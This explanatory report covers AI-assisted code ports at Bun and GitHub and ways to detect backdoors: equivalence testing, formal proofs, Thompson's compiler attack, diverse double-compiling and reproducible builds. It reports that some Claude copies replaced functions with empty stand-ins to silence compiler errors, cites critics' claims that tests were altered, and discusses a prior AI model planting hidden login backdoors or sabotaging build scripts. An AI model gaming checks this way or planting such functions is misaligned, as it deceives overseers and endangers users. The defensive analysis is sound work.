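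He wanted to stop recurring memory bugs. In Zig, programmers have to release memory themselves, and Bun often crashed or leaked memory because somebody had released it twice or not at all. The Rust compiler prevents many of these mistakes in ordinary code, but programmers can switch off some of its checks in blocks marked "unsafe", which hold about 4% of Bun's Rust code.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the result as a guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude at a time worked through all 1,448. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others reviewed it for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers saw the change but not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

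The first complete translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors. Some copies of Claude removed errors by replacing the affected functions with empty stand-ins, and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and says the problem stopped within hours.

Sumner relied on Bun's existing tests to check that the new version behaved like the old one. The tests are in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so they could run unchanged on either version. On Linux they made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms, and says nobody had skipped or deleted a test.

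Critics quoted in Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* complained that some tests had been altered so that the Rust version would pass. This could be true even if no tests were skipped or deleted. A firm that ports its code can avoid this dispute by having a person approve every change to a test's expected result.

Sumner read the translation guide, checked the reviewers' work and read "a lot of the code" beside the original. He can't have read most of it before the merge. At 200 lines an hour, someone reading day and night for 11 days would get through 52,800 lines, about 5% of the million that the change added. So no person had reviewed most of the new Bun when Sumner merged it, although two other copies of Claude had examined every line.

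### The defects that appeared later

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

In one case, the old code added a file to a list as part of checking a condition. Zig always carries out such a check, but Rust omits the equivalent check from the version that users receive, so that version no longer added the file. Programmers running the development version would not have noticed the problem. In another case, an old helper function ignored a leftover byte at the end of a text, while its Rust replacement crashed.

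A third fault shows how a port can carry over a dormant flaw and make it easier to trigger. The Zig code had an off-by-one error in a list of long filenames, which mattered only after about 8.4 million names. Claude had left a temporary value in the translation that made each block of the list much smaller. This lowered the limit to 270,272 names, which real projects reached. Rust stopped the program at that point. On Mac and Linux, the Zig version had no such safeguard and would have written past the end of the list.

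The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version, by Sumner's count, though some of those fixes came after the merge. The team has since run 11 rounds of AI security review and added continuous fuzzing of the code that reads files and text. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 17, and Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed".

### GitHub's port of the Copilot runtime

GitHub rewrote the runtime behind its Copilot coding agent more gradually. The runtime manages sessions, tools and calls to AI models, and the new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Stephen Toub writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size was impractical before agents. In a passage that Downie quotes in *Making the migration affordable* (2026), Toub estimates that the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

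GitHub's AI-assisted rewrite of the Copilot runtime in Rust took about 14.5 weeks and 128 proposed changes, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). An interface between the old language and Rust let old and new components run together, and GitHub used automated tests and human review. Engineer's Codex adds that each change replaced one component and that GitHub shipped 135 releases during the rewrite. GitHub (2026) announced that by late August the Copilot command-line tool ran on the Rust runtime, though its terminal interface was still in TypeScript.

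GitHub promoted the port as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other software. He also points out that no human read all 800,000 lines. The average change would have contained more than 6,000 lines, which would take over 30 hours to read carefully.

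Sumner preferred to replace everything at once because a gradual port needs temporary code to connect the old and new code. GitHub's way looks safer for the example firm, because the firm can switch back a single component if something fails.

### What a comparison of old and new can show

Equivalence testing means giving the old and the new program the same inputs and comparing their outputs. Willison (2026) quotes an account of porting part of the Ladybird browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. The port covered about 25,000 lines and took two weeks. The developer required both versions to produce identical output, byte for byte, and reports no regressions. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes the company's tool for translating C to Rust, which has equivalence testing built in.

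Suppose two versions differ on a share q of all possible inputs. The probability that n random comparisons all miss the difference is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If the versions differ on one input in 1,000, then 10,000 random comparisons will almost certainly reveal the difference. But if they differ only on one particular 64-bit number, random comparisons are as unlikely to hit that number as random tests are.

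Covert functions also make it harder to check a port by comparing it with the old code. Suppose the old login code accepts the password "let_me_in" for every account, and the new model translates those lines faithfully. The two versions then agree on every input, including the trigger, so even a complete comparison would find nothing wrong. If the new model leaves the lines out, the versions disagree on that password, but a tester who happened to try it might report the new version's refusal as a fault in the port.

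Reviewers can make the same mistake. At Bun, their job included checking that each Rust file behaved like the Zig original. A reviewer given only that instruction should object if the translation leaves out a backdoor. When the two versions differ unexpectedly, the firm should therefore consider that either could be wrong, and ask someone from the business which behaviour is right before anyone restores the old one.

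Still, a port is a good opportunity to search for hidden functions, because a model has to process every line anyway. The firm can have the model list each condition whose purpose it can't explain, and have a person review the list. This may miss a function hidden in a data file, as the XZ Utils backdoor was, since a port usually copies such files unchanged.

### A new stock of unread code

Porting the example firm's million lines would cost some $310,000 in AI model use at Bun's rate (about $165,000 for 535,496 lines of old code), or $150,000 at GitHub's (roughly $120,000 for 800,000 lines of new code). Reading the code is now harder than writing it, since reading the result once would take 5,000 hours, nearly three years of one person's work.

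If the firm ported all the code without reading the result, its unreviewed code would grow from 800,000 lines to a million, because unread lines would replace the 200,000 that people had read. The signatures for the highest-ranked files would also lapse, since they refer to code that no longer runs.

Rebuilding the code can also introduce flaws. It removes the old model's 100 serious hidden flaws, but if the new model makes one such flaw in every 10,000 lines, the firm gets 100 different ones. Users have had up to 18 months to run into faults in the old code, and the new code would need the same period of use. Theori found 66 access-control flaws in Gnuboard7 even though AI had rewritten the system to make it more secure.

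A rebuild is worthwhile where the new code will be clearly better than the old, for example because it's short enough for a person to read, or where the firm fears a planted function more than an ordinary mistake. In the second case, the new model should not see the old code at all, because agents tend to copy what they find nearby. A model told to "rewrite this file" with the file in front of it will probably produce something close to a port.

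### Proving small parts correct

Formal verification gives much stronger evidence than testing. A programmer or a model writes a mathematical specification and a proof that the code meets it, and a separate program checks each step of the proof. If the proof is valid, the code meets the specification for every input, including those that no one tested.

That includes triggers. Suppose the specification states that a login succeeds only if the password matches the one stored for that account. No valid proof can exist for a program that also accepts "let_me_in", however well its author has hidden the code that does this. The firm doesn't need to trust the model that wrote the proof, because the checker rejects invalid steps, but it does have to make sure that the model hasn't added an unproved assumption.

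The weak point is the specification. For the invoice feature, the firm might write:

for every customer c and invoice i, if download(c, i) returns a document, then owner(i) = c

A program that refuses every request meets this condition perfectly. The firm has to add a second one:

if owner(i) = c, then download(c, i) returns invoice i

Even then, the proof doesn't rule out a program that also copies each invoice into a public folder, because neither condition mentions folders. And if the login code logs a stranger in as customer c, the download function will correctly give the stranger c's invoices.

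Such faults occur in practice. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three formally verified systems for coordinating several computers and found 16 bugs. The proofs relied on false assumptions, mostly about the unverified code around the verified parts, such as the code for reading files or network messages.

Formal verification used to take so much work that it was limited to a few very small programs. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 its makers reported a proof for 8,700 lines of C, which had taken them about 20 person-years. AI models have changed this. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write programs with proofs from formal specifications. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for Rust) and 27% in Lean, and newer models probably do better.

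But the benchmark supplied the specifications, and writing those is the hard part for the firm. This is worth trying on a few hundred lines whose rules people can state exactly, such as the shared ownership check or the rounding of yen. Nobody could say precisely what to prove about a reports page.

### Thompson's compiler attack

All of this concerns source code, but a computer runs the compiled program. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture published in 1984, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that a compiler can add a backdoor to a program even if the source code of both the program and the compiler is clean.

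The attack works because many compilers compile themselves. A C compiler is often written in C, so programmers use the existing compiled version to build the next one. The compiled version can therefore contain information that is no longer in the source. Thompson's harmless example was the symbol \v, which stands for control character number 11. To add it to the compiler, a programmer first has to write the number 11 in the source. Once a compiler built from that source is in use, the programmer can replace the 11 with \v. The source then defines \v only as \v, and the number 11 is stored only in compiled versions of the compiler.

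The attack uses the same mechanism:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds code that accepts a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second change, which acts when the compiler compiles its own source. It inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this altered source and installs the result as the official compiler.
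4. The attacker deletes both changes from the source, which is now exactly as it was before.
5. Somebody compiles the clean compiler source with the installed compiler, which puts both changes back. The new compiler then adds the backdoor to the login program, and passes the changes on to its own successor.

After step 4, neither reading the source of the login program or the compiler nor rebuilding them from clean source would reveal the attack. Thompson had written working code for it, which the programmer Russ Cox published in 2023. The attack may fail once programmers have changed the login program or the compiler so much that the altered compiler no longer recognises it.

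Criminals have used a related method. In 2009 security companies found a virus called Induc that infected a standard library of the Delphi programming tool. Every program a developer built with an infected copy of Delphi contained the virus, even though the developer's own source code did not.

### Diverse double-compiling

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a method for detecting Thompson's attack, which he describes most fully in his 2009 doctoral thesis. The method, diverse double-compiling, needs the installed compiler (A), its source code (S), and a second compiler (T) from a different origin.

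1. Compile S with A and confirm that the result is identical to A. This shows that the build is repeatable and that S appears to be the right source.
2. Compile S with T. Call the result B1. Its bits will differ from A's, because T translates code in its own way, but it should do what S describes.
3. Compile S with B1. Call the result B2.
4. Compare B2 with A, bit by bit.

If A is a faithful translation of S, then A and B1 are both translations of the same source, so they should behave alike and produce the same output when they compile S. Compiling S with A produces A, and compiling S with B1 produces B2, so A and B2 should be identical. If A contains Thompson's changes, it will differ from B2, because A was not used to make B2.

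The conclusion assumes that T contains no matching attack, although T may have other faults that don't affect this test. It also assumes that T compiles S correctly and that S always produces the same output when it compiles the same input. The computer and the program that compares the files must be trustworthy too. Wheeler's requirement of a different origin has the same purpose as the firm's second reviewer from another developer. If one model had tampered with both compilers, their results could match and both be wrong.

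Wheeler applied the method to the widely used compiler GCC, with a compiler from Intel as T, and the results matched. The method also exposed a Lisp compiler that somebody had corrupted on purpose. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, because ordinary bugs can also cause differences, and Wheeler had to track some down when he tested a small C compiler. A match shows only that the compiled compiler corresponds to its source, so the method can't detect a backdoor in the source itself.

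### Reproducible and bootstrappable builds

An attacker can also interfere with a build without altering the compiler. In 2020 intruders at the American software company SolarWinds installed a program on the machine that built its product Orion. When a build started, the program replaced one source file with a backdoored version, then restored the original afterwards. The company's stored source code looked clean, and up to 18,000 customers installed the resulting update.

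A reproducible build would have given SolarWinds a way to notice the tampering. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets an identical program, bit for bit. The company could then have built Orion on a second, separate machine and seen that the two programs differed. Most builds need some work to become reproducible, because they record the time or a folder name in the finished program, or process files in an unpredictable order.

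The method can't detect anything in the material that both machines share. If the old model wrote a build script that adds a backdoor, both machines will run the script and add the backdoor. The method would also have missed the altered script in the XZ Utils download, though comparing that download with the project's Git repository would have revealed it.

A bootstrappable build avoids having to trust an inherited compiler. It starts from a program small enough for a person to check byte by byte, uses it to build a slightly more capable one, and continues up to a modern compiler. In 2023 the Linux distribution Guix did this from a 357-byte program, although it relied on some larger ready-made programs to run the steps. People who use this method still have to trust the source code at each stage, as well as the hardware.

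### What carries over from the old model's build tools

Thompson's attack is unlikely to affect most firms. Their compilers come from outside suppliers, and the old model could have altered one only if it had access to the compiler binary on the build machine. No model is publicly known to have done so. A firm can reinstall the compiler from the supplier on a fresh machine, which is much simpler than diverse double-compiling.

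Build scripts and code generators are the more realistic problem. A code generator writes code from a description. For example, it may read a list of database tables and write a function to fetch records from each. If the old model left the ownership check out of the generator, every function it writes will lack the check. If a programmer repairs one of those functions, the generator will overwrite the repair the next time it runs.

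| What the firm inherited | How it can affect new code | What ends the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Build script | It runs at every build, so it can add to or alter the new model's work | Replacing the script and building on a fresh machine |
| Code generator | It repeats its flaw in each function it writes | Repairing the generator, then generating all the code again |
| Stored results of earlier builds | The build may reuse old compiled parts after the source has changed | Deleting them and building everything from source |
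| Tool that builds its own next version | It can pass on something that is no longer in its source | Diverse double-compiling, or building it from an independent starting point |
| Build machine | Programs and settings left on it can interfere, as at SolarWinds | A new machine, with a second one to compare results |

An ordinary script stops affecting future builds once the firm deletes it, along with any copies and anything it installed. A program doesn't contain any part of the old model just because the model wrote it. Only a tool that helps build its own successor can hide a function the way Thompson described.

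Techzine points out that Claude helped to rewrite Bun, the software on which Claude Code runs. This is somewhat like a compiler that compiles itself, because a flaw in Bun could in principle affect the tool that programmers use to change Bun. There is no sign that this has happened. The loop is easier to inspect than Thompson's, because Bun's Rust source is public and a planted function would have to be somewhere in that source or in the build.

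### What the example firm should do with each part

The line counts here are invented and add up to the firm's million lines.

| Part | Lines | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help pages, reports and internal screens | 700,000 | Keep | A flaw does little harm, and new code would be just as unread |
| Yearly jobs and links to partners that nobody can explain | 160,000 | Isolate | Nobody can write the statement that a rebuild needs |
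| Payment and invoice calculations | 60,000 | Keep and repair | The code contains fixes worth having, and the firm can prove the rounding separately |
| File converters written in C | 40,000 | Isolate now, port later | Rust prevents most memory errors, and the expected output is easy to compare |
| The 200 functions that fetch customers' records | 20,000 | Keep and repair | One shared ownership check fixes them all |
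| Code generator | 12,000 | Keep and repair | Its output shows whether the repair worked |
| Login and permissions | 5,000 | Rebuild | A planted function would do the most harm here, and a person can read all the new code |
| Build and deployment scripts | 3,000 | Rebuild | Everything else passes through them |

The firm would rebuild only 8,000 lines, which a person can read in 40 hours. Porting the converters would add up to about $12,000 in AI model fees and 200 hours of reading. The firm should start with the build scripts, on a new machine, because a fault in them could undo repairs elsewhere.

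A firm that changed models only to get a better one could keep its login code if two independent reviewers found nothing serious in it. A firm that suspects sabotage should go further than the table and also rebuild the payment code, without showing the new model the old version. At 60,000 lines, this adds 300 hours of reading, and the new code will probably fail some customers in unusual cases that the old code handled.
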